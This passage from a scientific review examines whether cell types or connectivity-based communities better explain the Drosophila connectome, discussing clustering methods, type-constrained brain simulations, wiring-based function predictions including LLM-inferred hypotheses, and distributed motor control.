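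The choice of matrix can still affect which groups a method finds. Priebe, Park and colleagues (2018), in *On a 'Two Truths' Phenomenon in Spectral Graph Clustering*, compared the adjacency matrix with the normalised Laplacian, which divides each entry by the square root of the product of the two nodes' degrees. They used 114 connectomes from MRI scans of 57 people, in which each node is a small region of the brain. When they asked for two groups, the Laplacian mostly separated the left hemisphere from the right, each of which has dense internal connections. The adjacency matrix mostly separated grey matter from white matter, one of which has dense internal connections while the other has sparse connections both internally and to the first.

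Both divisions are real, but an analyst who tries only one matrix could mistake its bias towards one division for a property of the brain. According to *Beyond the Laplacian* (2025), most work uses a single type of embedding, usually the Laplacian, which tends to find dense groups.

### Groups with no internal edges in the larva

The larval mushroom body shows that groups like A exist in a real brain. Priebe and colleagues analysed 213 neurons of four kinds from its right side. They found edges in only eight of the 16 possible combinations:

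| | To Kenyon cells | To input neurons | To output neurons | To projection neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 100 Kenyon cells | Yes | Yes | Yes | None |
| From 21 input neurons | Yes | None | Yes | None |
| From 29 output neurons | None | Yes | Yes | None |
| From 63 projection neurons | Yes | None | None | None |

Neither the projection neurons nor the input neurons connect to others of their own kind. Even so, adjacency embedding put 61 of the 63 projection neurons in one cluster, with only two Kenyon cells. Another cluster contained 19 of the 21 input neurons and nothing else. A third contained 28 of the 29 output neurons.

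By contrast, Kunin and colleagues' density-based method mixed these kinds of neuron within its communities. In this circuit, a more general grouping method finds groups much closer to cell types.

The Kenyon cells, however, were split among three clusters, which held 25, 57 and 16 of them. These clusters roughly follow the neurons' ages, which Priebe and colleagues inferred from the number of claw-shaped branches on each cell. Most of the 25 are among the oldest cells, and all of the 16 are among the youngest. With fewer clusters, the Kenyon cells stayed divided and the other kinds were merged or split instead. Priebe and colleagues concluded that Kenyon cells vary continuously and replaced their clusters with a curve running from old to young. A block model has to divide such a continuum into groups, so the boundaries between those groups may not mean much.

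### Two analyses of one larval brain

Two teams have applied these general methods to the whole larval brain, using the same map, and described the results in nearly opposite terms.

Winding and colleagues used adjacency embedding. They separated the connections within each hemisphere from those between hemispheres, and replaced synapse counts with ranks so that a few very strong connections would not dominate. They embedded each part separately, aligned the left side with the right, and averaged the positions of each left-right pair of neurons. The clustering algorithm then split a group of neurons in two whenever two clusters fitted their positions better than one. It stopped splitting a group once the group was down to about 32 neurons or had gone through eight rounds of splitting.

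This produced 93 clusters. The clustering did not use neuron shape, but the average similarity in shape within a cluster was 0.80, compared with 0.5 by chance. The scores are ranks, so 0.80 means roughly that two neurons in a cluster are more alike in shape than 80% of all pairs in the same hemisphere. The clusters also correlated with where descending neurons end in the nerve cord, which the clustering did not use either. Winding and colleagues call the clusters neuron types and consider their method better suited to finding types than to finding "densely connected processing modules".

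Betzel, Puxeddu and Seguin (2024), in *Hierarchical communities in the larval Drosophila connectome*, fitted a nested block model to 2,952 of the neurons. This kind of model sorts neurons into groups, those groups into larger groups, and so on. They drew 10,000 good partitions from the model and combined them into a single partition with seven levels. The levels contain 2, 4, 6, 10, 20, 36 and 77 groups, which they call communities.

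For every pair of communities, Betzel and colleagues compared the density of connections inside each community with the density between the two. They classed 94% of the pairs as assortative, meaning that connections were denser inside both communities than between them. Another 4% had a dense core connected to a sparse periphery, and 2% were disassortative, with denser connections between the two communities than inside them. Interneurons, which connect other neurons within the brain, were especially common in the cores and in the disassortative pairs. Many of them belong to the mushroom body.

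The communities also matched known functions. At the level with ten communities, one had unusually many neurons that sense body position, and another had unusually many for vision and taste. Betzel and colleagues compared these overlaps with random labellings in which nearby neurons still tended to share a label. This test is stricter than the shuffle Kunin and colleagues used, because being compact isn't enough for a community to pass it.

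### Why the two results seem to disagree

Part of the disagreement is about scale. Winding and colleagues emphasise their 93 finest clusters, which have about 30 neurons each, while Betzel and colleagues mainly describe the level with ten communities, which average almost 300 neurons. A group of 300 neurons can include many cell types and most of their partners, so it can more easily have dense internal connections. At their finest levels, the two analyses have similar numbers of groups.

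The methods also differ in how they handle the two sides of the brain. Winding and colleagues averaged left-right pairs of neurons to avoid clusters from only one side. Mirror-image neurons usually have the same role but may share few partners, so averaging them makes the clusters more like cell types. Betzel and colleagues gave their model no information about which side each neuron was on.

The 94% figure can also mislead, because it counts pairs of communities rather than synapses or neurons. Most pairs in a sparse network hardly connect, so two communities with modest internal connections easily qualify as assortative. With 77 communities, one could connect more densely to four others than to itself, and most of its synapses could be with other communities, yet 72 of its 76 pairings (95%) could still be assortative. The figure does show that few groups in this partition resemble group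 A, which has no internal connections.

The teams' checks don't distinguish types from communities either. Neurons that lie close together tend to have similar NBLAST scores and to share partners, so dense communities would probably also score above 0.5 for shape. "Enriched for a cell type" means only that a community has more neurons of that type than expected, so it may contain several types, or only part of one. For example, Betzel and colleagues found that one community was enriched for both Kenyon cells and mushroom body output neurons.

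Betzel and colleagues compared their partition with some of Winding and colleagues' clusters and found the two moderately similar. Winding and colleagues note that many of their 93 clusters have strong internal connections. A version of modularity maximisation also gave communities similar to those from the block model. At scales of tens to hundreds of neurons, then, many groups in the larval brain have both similar partners and dense internal connections, and each analysis emphasises a different one of these properties.

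Neither analysis provides much evidence about finer cell types. About 93% of larval brain neurons have a counterpart on the other side, and in the adult a type often consists of just one such pair. The rule that stops dividing a group at about 32 neurons makes it impossible to find types this small. The larva is also poorly suited to studying the sharpest conflict between types and communities, which occurs in circuits that are repeated many times. Its brain has about 3,000 neurons, too few for anything like the adult's 800 visual columns.

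### Adult neurons and the mouse retina

*Circuit analysis of the Drosophila brain using connectivity-based neuronal classification reveals organization* (Mehta, Goldin and Ascoli, 2023) applies a block model to 19,902 adult neurons. Its wiring data is much weaker than a connectome from electron microscopy, because the connections were inferred from light-microscope images of individual neurons, which other researchers had aligned to a standard brain. Mehta and colleagues assumed a 15% chance of a connection wherever a segment of one neuron's axon overlapped a segment of another neuron's dendrite.

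They generated 100 random networks from these probabilities, clustered each with adjacency embedding, and kept groups of neurons that were clustered together in at least 95% of the networks. This gave 54 classes containing 15,571 neurons. They discarded the rest, including any group of fewer than 100 neurons, so most cell types in the central brain could not have appeared.

Other researchers had already divided the same neurons into communities by maximising modularity. Mehta and colleagues measured how much each grouping revealed about the other, using normalised mutual information:

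$$\text{NMI}_{X\to Y}=\frac{I(X;Y)}{H(Y)}$$

$H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about a neuron's group in *Y*, and $I(X;Y)$ is how much knowing its group in *X* reduces that uncertainty. Knowing a neuron's class reduced the uncertainty about its community by 84%, while knowing its community reduced the uncertainty about its class by only 43%.

Mehta and colleagues attribute this asymmetry to the block model's ability to detect more kinds of structure, but a difference in scale could also produce it. The mutual information $I(X;Y)$ is the same in both directions, so the two percentages imply that the class labels contain almost twice as much information as the community labels (0.84/0.43 ≈ 1.95). Randomly splitting each community would create pieces that predict the communities perfectly, while the communities would predict the pieces poorly. The result shows that the classes mostly fit inside the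 communities, but not that the classes are better units.

The classes also agreed poorly with shape categories, scoring below 0.30. This need not conflict with the high similarity in Winding and colleagues' clusters, because NBLAST takes position into account and Mehta and colleagues' shape categories do not. Mehta and colleagues' classes agreed better with categories based on position, scoring about 0.60. Some agreement is inevitable because they inferred the connections from neurons overlapping in space.

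The idea of discovering cell types automatically goes back at least to *Automatic discovery of cell types and microcircuitry from neural connectomics* (Jonas and Kording, 2014). Jonas and Kording tested a block model on 950 cells from a mouse retina, which, like the fly's optic lobe, repeats its circuits across the visual field. Using connections alone, the model found small patches of neighbouring cells, which they describe as "essentially local cliques", rather than cell types.

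Although a block model does not require dense groups, they can still fit a repeated circuit better than cell types do. Two cells of the same type at opposite ends of the retina have different partners, so location predicts their connections better than type does. Fly researchers avoid this by counting partners by type. Jonas and Kording instead let the probability of a connection depend on both the cells' types and the distance between them. With this change, the groups spread across the retina, as types should, and agreed better with the anatomists' types. Agreement was best when the model also used the depths of each cell's body and synapses, though it still found fewer types than the 71 anatomists had listed.

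All the models Jonas and Kording tried predicted missing connections fairly well, scoring around 0.9, where 1 is perfect, but they differed widely in how well they recovered types. So a grouping can describe the wiring accurately without corresponding to cell types. The same method sorted transistors in part of the MOS 6502, an old microprocessor, into kinds that a chip designer would recognise, such as those that store a value between clock ticks.

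### Communities as a result of wiring between types

If types describe the wiring well enough, some communities should follow from them. The clearest test uses the shuffle that kept the wiring between each pair of types in the male CNS and left the compass set about as isolated as before. Kopel later measured how a random walker behaves inside the set after this treatment:

| Measure | Real wiring | Shuffled, keeping counts between types | Shuffled, keeping counts between broad classes |
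|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent in the set, divided by time needed to settle inside it | 1.92 | 1.95 to 1.96 | 0.03 to 0.08 |
| Difference between walkers from different starting neurons after 8 steps (0 to 1) | 0.26 | 0.25 to 0.26 | 1.00 |
| Difference between such walkers that is visible when they leave (0 to 1) | 0.27 | 0.27 | 1.00 |
| Chance of stepping into the central complex from the mushroom body, relative to the antennal lobe | 9.2 | 9.2 | 1.2 |

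The shuffle that kept the counts between types reproduced every measure. The shuffle that kept only the counts between broad classes of neuron did not preserve the set, and a walker left it at 99% of steps, compared with about 12% in the real wiring.

Some of this agreement is automatic. If a set consists of whole types, a shuffle that keeps the number of synapses between types also keeps the number that leave the set, so a walker should escape about as often as before. Even dividing the brain into two groups, the compass set and everything else, would have preserved the escape rate. The measures of what happens inside the set are more informative, because the shuffle could have changed how quickly the walker settles but didn't.

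The result therefore shows that types are sufficient to explain this community, but other groupings might explain it too. Knowing that the compass neurons form a community is not enough to infer which types connect to which.

The result also helps explain why the set appears in three flies, because strong connections between types recur from animal to animal. Kopel similarly concludes that the wiring between types is the feature the three flies share.

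How far this extends to other communities is uncertain. Kopel ran the shuffle only on the male and did not preregister it. In much of the central brain, a type has one neuron per hemisphere, so the shuffle has little to rearrange and would probably preserve almost any large community. The compass suits the test better because several of its types have many members, such as EL, which has 18.

The walker also treats inhibitory and excitatory synapses alike. When Kopel included the signs of the connections in a simple linear model, the compass set no longer settled before its activity faded.

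Even in the compass, the measures do not detect everything the shuffle removes. The neurons form a ring, and the position of a bump of activity on the ring corresponds to the fly's heading. This correspondence depends on which members of each type connect to which, so the shuffled circuit would probably lose track of the heading while remaining just as isolated from the rest of the brain.

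## Do cell types help to predict what neurons do?

A connectome shows how many synapses connect two neurons, but not how strongly each synapse acts or how quickly each neuron responds. A simulation needs values for both, but nobody has measured them for every neuron in a brain. If neurons of the same cell type behave alike, the simulation can use one set of values for all of them. *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (Lappalainen, Tschopp et al., 2024) used this approach to simulate the circuits that detect motion.

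### A visual system with 734 free parameters

The simulation has 45,669 neurons of 64 types, arranged in 721 columns. Lappalainen and colleagues combined older maps of small parts of the optic lobe and assumed that the wiring repeats identically in every column. The voltage $V_i$ of neuron *i* follows this equation:

$$\tau_{t}\,\frac{dV_i}{dt}=-V_i+V^{\text{rest}}_{t}+\sum_j \alpha_{ts}\,\sigma_{ts}\,N_{ij}\,f(V_j)+e_i$$

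Here *t* is the type of neuron *i*, and *s* is the type of neuron *j*, which sends signals to *i* through $N_{ij}$ synapses. The sign $\sigma_{ts}$ is +1 if the connection excites and −1 if it inhibits. The output $f(V_j)$ is zero below a threshold and rises linearly above it. The last term, $e_i$, is the light reaching neuron *i*, which is zero for all neurons except photoreceptors.

Three quantities are unknown: the time constant $\tau_t$, which sets how quickly a neuron responds, its resting voltage, and the strength $\alpha_{ts}$ of a single synapse from type *s* to type *t*. All neurons of a type share these values. Ten synapses from an Mi1 neuron to a T4 neuron are therefore twice as strong as five, but five synapses from a Tm3 neuron may be stronger or weaker than five or ten from an Mi1 neuron.

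One large neuron, CT1, counts as two types because its parts in different regions act separately. That makes 65 time constants, 65 resting voltages and 604 synapse strengths, one for each pair of types that connect. Lappalainen and colleagues show how each assumption reduces the number of values to estimate:

| Assumption added | Free parameters |
|---|---|
| None (any neuron may connect to any other) | about 2.2 billion |
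| Neurons of one type share values, and every column has the same wiring | about 3 million |
| Connections reach only nearby columns | about 385,000 |
| Only the type-to-type connections found in the connectome exist | about 55,000 |
| Strength is proportional to the number of synapses | 734 |

The team also used type labels to assign each connection a sign, excitatory or inhibitory, because synapse counts don't show it. They looked up which neurotransmitters each type produces, mostly using measurements of gene activity in known cell types, and had to guess for a minority of types.

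The team found the 734 values by training the simulation to estimate optic flow, the direction and speed of movement at each point in an image. The training used 23 sequences from the animated film *Sintel* and no recordings of real neurons. A small decoder network turned the simulated activity into an estimate of the flow. Detecting motion requires comparing the current image with earlier ones, and the decoder received only the current activity, so the simulated neurons had to make the comparison.

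### How well the simulation matched recordings

The team trained the model 50 times, focused on the ten versions that estimated motion best, and compared them with recordings from 26 published studies.

Many visual neurons respond more strongly either when light increases or when it decreases. Experiments had established this preference for 32 cell types, and the models' median prediction was right for all 32. The best single model was right for 30.

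The models also reproduced the behaviour of T4 and T5, the fly's best-known motion detectors. T4 neurons respond to moving bright edges and T5 neurons to moving dark ones, and each has four subtypes that prefer different directions. In the models, a T4 neuron receives fast excitation from the centre of its field of view and slower inhibition from one side, mainly through Mi4. The direction of movement determines whether the inhibition arrives in time to cancel the excitation. Experiments had pointed to the same mechanism. The models also correctly predicted that the main inputs to T4 and T5 are not selective for direction.

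Labelling every cell type whose inputs could support direction selectivity as direction-selective would have done worse. A neuron can only detect direction if its inputs are spread unevenly over several columns, and the team estimated that 19 types have such inputs. The models predicted that only 12 of these are direction-selective, including all eight subtypes of T4 and T5. Another of the 12, TmY3, receives no input from known motion detectors, so it may belong to a separate motion pathway. The models also made mistakes, such as the best group's prediction that Tm4's voltage rises in response to a brief flash of light.

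Most of these results were already known from experiments. Nern and colleagues recount that an earlier partial map had shown that T4 and T5 receive different kinds of input at different points along their branches, which prompted a decade of experiments. Lappalainen and colleagues chose motion detection because so much was known about it, which made the model easy to check, but the fly's other circuits may be harder to simulate.

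The wiring and the task did not always lead to a single prediction. Across the 50 versions, T4c neurons correctly preferred upward motion in one group of models, preferred downward motion in another, and had no preference in a third. The average error on the training task was 5.297 for the upward group, 5.316 for the downward group and 5.357 for the third, so error on the task was barely lower for the correct direction than for its opposite. A single recording from T4c can identify the correct group, and the models in that group also give the right responses for Mi4 and Mi9.

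### What happened in the control models

To find out which ingredients mattered, Lappalainen and colleagues removed them in turn.

| What the model had | Preference for light or dark | Direction preference of T4 and T5 |
|---|---|---|
| Full wiring, trained values for each type | Accurate | Accurate |
| Full wiring, random values for each type | Accurate | Poor |
| Connections between neurons and their signs, but no synapse counts | Accurate | Selective for direction, but often the wrong one |
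| Only which types connect to which | Poor | Poor |

The perfect score on light and dark is weak evidence for the trained values, because random values also did well. The preference for light or dark seems to follow mostly from the wiring and the signs. Direction selectivity is better evidence, since it required both the detailed wiring and the training.

The last row shows that types alone are not enough. When the model was given the fact that Mi9 connects to T4, but not which Mi9 neurons contact which T4 neurons, it had to learn the spatial pattern from the task, and it predicted activity poorly. In the successful model, a neuron's type determined how it behaved and its position determined which partners it had. In the earlier two-column example, such a model would need both a neuron's type, Q, and its location, column 1.

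The team also tried coarser types. Giving the four T4 subtypes one shared set of values, and the four T5 subtypes another, did not make the predictions worse, probably because the subtypes differ mainly in their wiring, which the model still included. Merging all the types into three classes (excitatory, inhibitory and mixed) made the predictions as poor as random values did.

This suggests that a model of motion detection needs more than three kinds of neuron, but it doesn't show that cell types are the best way to define those kinds. Merging the types also removed most of the free parameters, and a model with fewer parameters may do worse however its neurons are grouped. A stronger control would keep 65 groups and assign the types to them at random.

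Another of the team's experiments suggests that predicting activity in some circuits may not require cell types. They built artificial networks that recognise handwritten digits, then trained copies that had the same connections but not their strengths. The copies had no cell types, so they had to learn the strength of each connection separately. When only 10% of possible connections existed, the activity of neurons in the copies had a median correlation of 0.85 with that in the originals. With 80% of connections, the correlation fell to 0.38. Sparse wiring, like sharing values within a cell type, leaves a model with fewer unknown values to fit. Adding noisy estimates of the strengths raised the correlation above 0.9 at every density.

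### Trained values do not transfer between maps

If the values for each type describe real properties of the neurons, they should also work with a map of another fly. In October 2026, Yad and Nabila tested this for the compass circuit. They trained networks based on the wiring of four flies to remember a heading after the cue disappeared. Some networks had one adjustable gain (a multiplier on a neuron's output) per neuron, and others had one per cell type. Of 40 networks, 36 learned the task, with errors of 0.3 to 1.6 degrees.

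These networks were fragile. Changing all the connection strengths by 1% raised the error to between 10 and 28 degrees. When Yad and Nabila moved the trained values to another fly's wiring, the median error was 82 to 92 degrees, about as bad as guessing, which gives 90. The networks even failed on a version of the same fly's map that included more weak connections.

Networks with one gain per type transferred to other wiring with a smaller increase in error, relative to their error on their own wiring, than networks with one gain per neuron. This is weak evidence in favour of types at best, because both kinds performed near chance after the transfer. The difference therefore mostly reflects how accurate they were on their own wiring.

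Yad and Nabila then trained more robust networks by adding noise, moved them to new wiring, and readjusted about 30 gains, one for each cell type.

| Difference between the two maps | Median error before readjusting | Median error after |
|---|---|---|
| Same fly, different filtering of connections | 45° | 8° |
| Same fly, different synapse detector | 83° | 61° |
| Different fly | 88° | 57° |

Adjusting the types could correct for the loss of weak connections, but not for a different synapse detector or a different fly. So trained values may describe one reconstruction of one brain rather than the properties of the cell types.

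The compass needs unusually precise tuning because its activity must neither grow nor fade if it is to hold a heading without any input. Motion detectors may tolerate more error because they respond to a continuing stream of images. Lappalainen and colleagues report no similar test on a second map, so it is unknown whether their 734 values would transfer.

### A whole-brain model with one free parameter

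In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) simulated 127,400 FlyWire neurons and gave them all the same electrical properties, regardless of cell type, using values from earlier studies. Each neuron rests at −52 millivolts and fires when its voltage reaches −45. The only free parameter is the strength of a single synapse, which is the same throughout the brain. Each neuron excites or inhibits others depending on its transmitter, which software had predicted. The model needs no training. The user makes some neurons fire and sees which others fire in response.

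Shiu and colleagues first simulated activating the neurons that taste sugar. A hungry fly that tastes sugar extends its proboscis, and the motor neuron MN9 lifts the largest segment. MN9 fired in every simulation with the real wiring, but in only one of 100 with shuffled connection strengths. The simulation also activated all ten cell types that earlier experiments had linked to this response. It correctly predicted that eight of the ten can trigger MN9 by themselves, but identified only three of the five that are necessary for the response to sugar.

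The largest test covered 106 cell types from the fly's main feeding region. The team activated each type in the simulation, then did the same in living flies using light. The model predicted that 11 types would activate MN9, and ten of them did make flies extend the proboscis. Four of the other 95 types also caused extension, so the model was right for 101 of 106 types, or 95%. Because most types don't cause extension, predicting "no" for every type would have been right for 92 of them, or 87%. The better evidence is that the model correctly identified ten of the 14 types that do, with one false alarm.

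Overall, Shiu and colleagues tested 164 predictions and found that 91% agreed with experiments. Without the screen of 106 types, the figure is 84%. Some of the correct predictions were new or surprising:

- **Taste:** Researchers had thought that a group of taste neurons labelled by the receptor Ir94e attracts flies to low concentrations of salt. The model predicted that these neurons would suppress the proboscis response to weak sugar but not completely block it for strong sugar. Experiments confirmed both predictions.
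- **Touch:** Two groups of sensory neurons in the antennae connect directly to aBN1, a neuron that triggers grooming. The groups make 103 and 78 synapses onto it, but the model predicted that only the first would activate it strongly. Recordings agreed. In the simulation, three inhibitory neurons block the second group.

The model missed the effect of a cell type called Phantom, which may work by inhibiting another inhibitory neuron. This is probably because neurons in the model are silent until something excites them, so activating an inhibitory neuron on its own has no effect on the others. The model also failed on Usnea, a type that seems to rely on neuropeptides, chemical signals that the model leaves out.

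These results show that a model can make useful predictions without separate values for each cell type. They are compatible with the findings of Lappalainen and colleagues, because the two models were used to answer different questions. Shiu and colleagues mostly asked whether activity reaches a given neuron, and they warn that their model may get precise timing wrong. Differences between cell types matter more for modelling T4, because it depends on the relative timing of its inputs.

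Shiu and colleagues needed cell type labels to choose which sensory neurons to activate in their simulation, and later to find the simulated neurons in a living fly. Running the simulation required only the individual neurons, their connections and their transmitters.

### Predicting a function from wiring

Researchers can sometimes predict what neurons do from their wiring without running a simulation. In *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, Seung (2024) studied Dm3, a group of neurons in the medulla whose responses nobody had recorded. Matsliah and colleagues had divided them into three types, whose branches point in different directions.

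Dm3 neurons get their strongest input from Tm1 neurons. Each column has one Tm1 neuron, which responds to roughly one point in the fly's view. For each of 1,273 Dm3 neurons, Seung located the Tm1 neurons that contact it and found that they tend to lie in a line. These patches of Tm1 neurons are about four times as long as they are wide, and each Dm3 type's patches run along a different axis of the eye's hexagonal grid. Seung therefore predicted that each type responds best to dark lines or edges at one orientation.

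The connections between types supported this idea. Each Dm3 type mostly inhibits the two other Dm3 types and the one of three TmY types that should prefer roughly the perpendicular orientation. This inhibition would sharpen the neurons' preferences. Each TmY type also excites other neurons of its own type, which could help a fly to see a broken outline as continuous. Researchers had proposed both arrangements for the visual cortex of mammals decades earlier.

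Later recordings in living flies confirmed the Dm3 prediction, according to the review *Connectomes* (Kyllmann and Keesey, 2026). Connectomes have also helped to predict the visual inputs to the compass. In *Connectomic reconstruction predicts visual features used for navigation*, Garner, Kind and colleagues (2024) inferred what certain types of ring neuron respond to and confirmed this with recordings.

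The Dm3 prediction depended on fine cell types. If Seung had averaged the input maps of all Dm3 neurons, the three orientations would have blurred into a rounder patch. The prediction also depended on knowing where individual neurons are, because the type-to-type matrix shows that Tm1 connects to Dm3 but does not show that the Tm1 neurons lie in a line.

Other predictions are less certain. The TmY neurons send signals to LC15 and LC10e, two types that carry visual information into the central brain. LC15 receives input from all three TmY types, which fits earlier recordings showing that it responds to bars at any orientation. LC10e receives input mainly from two of the three. It could detect corners if it fires only when both are active, but not if either is enough. The wiring diagram doesn't show which is true because it doesn't include the neuron's firing threshold.

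### Language models and 9,000 cell types

Seung's method takes a lot of expert work, and the fly brain has thousands of types. In *Neural circuit function inference with LLMs* (August 2026), Yin and Cardona tried to automate this kind of reasoning. They first used language models to collect descriptions of what 411 cell types do from the scientific literature. They then gave a language model the connections of each type in the brain and the known functions of related types, and asked it to infer what the type does. This produced hypotheses for about 9,000 types.

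Yin and Cardona checked the results on 488 types with known functions, hiding each type's own function from the model. They used another language model to score how similar in meaning each inferred description was to the published one. The inferred descriptions were closer to the right type's description than to those of other types, but the typical difference was only 0.088 on a scale where 1 means identical. Replacing all the names with dummy names barely changed the scores, so the model wasn't just repeating text about each type from its training data.

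These scores show that the descriptions are related, but not that they are correct. Yin and Cardona acknowledge that two descriptions may be similar because they concern the same general behaviour. For example, "detects food odours" and "ignores food odours" would probably score as similar.

They found one suitable study published after the language model's release, which reported that the visual neuron LoVPN becomes more active when the fly loses its antennae, which carry smell and other senses. The language model had inferred that LoVPN responds to visual objects only when other senses are quiet, and had named one of the neurons responsible. The match is impressive, but it is a single case. Plausible explanations are also easy to find, because the wiring is so dense that about 80% of cell types can reach one another within five connections. Experiments on a random sample of the 9,000 hypotheses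 would be much more informative.

### Why experimenters can reach types but seldom communities

All of these predictions concern cell types partly because fly researchers can control neurons by type. They use genetic lines called driver lines, whose workings Kyllmann and Keesey explain. In each line, a short piece of DNA called an enhancer switches on a protein called GAL4 in certain cells. GAL4 then switches on any gene that researchers have placed under its control, such as one that makes neurons fire in response to light. Most enhancers are active in several kinds of cell, so the split-GAL4 method uses two enhancers, each switching on half of the protein. Only cells in which both are active have a working GAL4. This often narrows the target to nearly a single cell type.

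NeuronBridge compares neurons in a connectome with microscope images of driver lines, so researchers can find a line for a newly discovered type. One team used it to find a line for LT52, a visual type first identified in the whole-brain connectome. Recordings then showed that LT52 responds more strongly to the fly's own movements than to visual objects.

The method works because neurons of one type tend to use the same genes, so it can't separate communities that contain the same types. For example, a driver line for PFG would target the PFG neurons in all of Kunin and colleagues' small PFG–hΔK communities. Researchers could target a larger community made up of whole types by combining several lines, but each extra line adds work and may label unwanted cells.

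Coverage is incomplete even for cell types. Shiu and colleagues used a collection of lines for 138 cell types in the feeding region, but could identify only 106 of those types in FlyWire.

### Does easy access exaggerate the value of types?

Yin and Cardona argue that analysing a connectome by cell type "precisely matches the resolution of functional experiments". This is practical, but it also biases the evidence. The recordings that Lappalainen and colleagues used to judge their model describe how each cell type responds, so they would not reveal a difference between two communities that contain the same types. Yin and Cardona left out published findings about groups of types because they could not tell which type was responsible. Type boundaries can even depend on the available tools. For example, Nern and colleagues kept Dm6 and Dm19 as separate types partly because separate driver lines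 exist for them.

Researchers have tested hundreds of predictions about types and very few about communities. They would have done so even if communities were equally informative, so counting confirmed predictions makes the advantage of types look larger than it is.

The success rate is harder to explain by access to driver lines, because a driver line only makes a prediction testable. The predictions about Dm3 and the Ir94e neurons could easily have failed. Access also can't explain why Lappalainen and colleagues' model got worse when they merged its types into three classes, because they judged both versions against the same recordings. However, that result compares fine types with coarse ones, so it isn't direct evidence about communities.

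### The missing comparison

No published simulation appears to give neurons in the same community shared parameters, so nobody has compared the two groupings directly. One could compare them using Lappalainen and colleagues' public model, keeping its neurons, wiring and training task. One version would share parameters within types and another within communities, with the same number of groups in each. A third version, with the same number of random groups, would show how much any grouping into that many groups helps.

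If each community in the optic lobe were a single column, Mi1 and Mi4 would have the same time constant, although T4 relies on excitation from Mi1 arriving before inhibition from Mi4. The columns also have the same wiring and the same task, so training would probably give them similar values. All neurons would then in effect share one set of values, which is even coarser than the three classes that failed.

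The central brain is harder to predict. Many cell types there have only one neuron per hemisphere, so sharing values within a type removes few parameters. Sharing them within a community would remove many more, but would treat quite different neurons as alike.

Communities might be more useful for deciding which neurons to simulate together. Lappalainen and colleagues, for example, had to choose 64 cell types to include in their model. A good community for this purpose would behave much the same with or without the rest of the brain, but there is little evidence on whether the known communities do so. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* notes that clustering the hemibrain recovered well-studied circuits, but that it is unclear under what dynamics these would carry out distinct computations. The paper instead looks for groups in a model of the brain's activity, and finds small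 "eigencircuits" that have little effect on neurons outside them when stimulated.

Shiu and colleagues' model could provide a similar test for communities. A researcher could activate the same sensory neurons twice, first with the whole brain intact and then after cutting the connections into a community from neurons outside it, except those carrying the stimulus. If activity inside the community hardly changed, the community would be a useful unit for simulation, even if each of its neurons still needed the values of its cell type.

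## When does a larger or a smaller unit explain more than a cell type?

The male fly's nervous system has 11,710 cell types, still too many to consider one by one. To explain how a fly walks or feeds, researchers usually need larger groups, which they can build from types or find with a community-detection algorithm. Other questions, such as which odours a fly has learned to avoid, depend on differences between neurons of the same type.

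### Influence between distant neurons

*Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* uses several kinds of large group to study how the nervous system controls behaviour. In the classical view, sensory signals travel to the brain, a central region selects an action, and the nerve cord carries it out. The main alternative is distributed control, in which many semi-independent circuits each link certain senses to certain muscles.

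To compare these views, the BANC team estimated how strongly each neuron can affect every other, including through neurons in between. Their measure, influence, comes from a simple simulation. A constant signal enters one neuron, and the activity of every other neuron is a weighted sum of the activity of its inputs. The weight of a connection is the share of the receiving neuron's input synapses that it supplies. The activity settles at

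$$r=(I-W)^{-1}s=s+Ws+W^2s+W^3s+\dots$$

Here *s* marks the stimulated neuron, *W* is the table of weights and *I* is the identity matrix. The term *Ws* is the effect through one connection, *W*²*s* is that through two connections, and so on. The team rescaled the weights to keep the sum finite and ignored connections with fewer than five synapses.

Suppose neuron A supplies 10% of B's input, and B supplies 20% of C's. If we hold A's activity at 1 and skip the rescaling, B settles at 0.1 and C at 0.02. If A also supplies 1% of C's input directly, C settles at 0.03. The team takes the logarithm and adds 24 to avoid negative scores, so with natural logarithms A's influence is about 21.7 on B and 20.5 on C. Each extra connection on a route multiplies the effect by a fraction, so the logarithm falls roughly in proportion to the number of connections. Influence therefore mainly measures how far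 apart two neurons are in the network.

The calculation is fast enough that the team could score all roughly 24 billion pairs of neurons. But it treats excitatory and inhibitory synapses alike, so a high score doesn't show whether one neuron activates another or silences it. The team warns that the scores can't replace experiments.

The team first used influence to compare body parts, grouping sensory neurons by the body part they monitor and effector neurons (which control muscles, glands or internal organs) by the body part they act on. Most groups of effector neurons received their strongest influence from sensory neurons in the same body part. For example, sensory neurons in the pharynx have the strongest influence on the motor neurons that move it. Those movements change what the sensory neurons detect, so the two groups form a feedback loop. Signals from more distant body parts also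 reach the loop. For instance, sensory neurons in the crop, where the fly stores food, could slow feeding when the crop fills too quickly.

These local loops are the study's most direct evidence for distributed control. To find them, the team needed to know only which body part each sensory and effector neuron serves, not its cell type or community.

### Clusters of ascending and descending neurons

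Descending neurons carry signals from the brain to the nerve cord, and ascending neurons carry signals from the nerve cord to the brain. The BANC connectome has 1,316 descending and 1,849 ascending neurons, in about 1,000 cell types. The BANC team found that most of these neurons influence several body parts, which suggests that they coordinate the local loops.

To look for a division of labour, the team grouped the cell types by the similarity of their direct connections. They counted each type's partners by type, compared the counts by cosine similarity, and applied hierarchical clustering. This produced 17 clusters of whole cell types. The team used influence only afterwards, to name the clusters.

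For example, neurons that detect looming objects strongly influence one cluster, which influences the motor neurons of the legs and wings. This cluster also contains most of the ascending and descending neurons already known to help flies escape, so the team named it "threat response". Thirteen of the clusters are named after behaviours or bodily functions, such as walking, feeding and control of the internal organs, and the other four after senses, such as touch.

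Two descending neurons can share one of these clusters simply because both receive signals about looming objects and both contact leg circuits, so the clusters are not communities in the strict sense.

The cluster names are provisional, because experiments had established a function for only 9.3% of the ascending and descending neurons. The algorithm also put three types that trigger escape take-offs in the "taste–touch" cluster, and the team moved them to "threat response" by hand. They attribute the mistake to reconstruction errors in these unusually large neurons. That explanation is plausible, but because the three types were moved by hand, their presence in "threat response" can't count as evidence that the clusters match behaviour.

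The clusters are most useful for studying how behaviours interact, because 17 clusters have only 272 possible one-way relationships, compared with about a million for a thousand types. The team found that the walking and threat-response clusters strongly influence the postural control cluster, perhaps because a fly has to change its posture to walk or escape. The flight steering and head orienting clusters strongly influence each other. The team compares this arrangement to subsumption architecture in robotics, in which semi-independent modules each handle one behaviour and some can use or override others.

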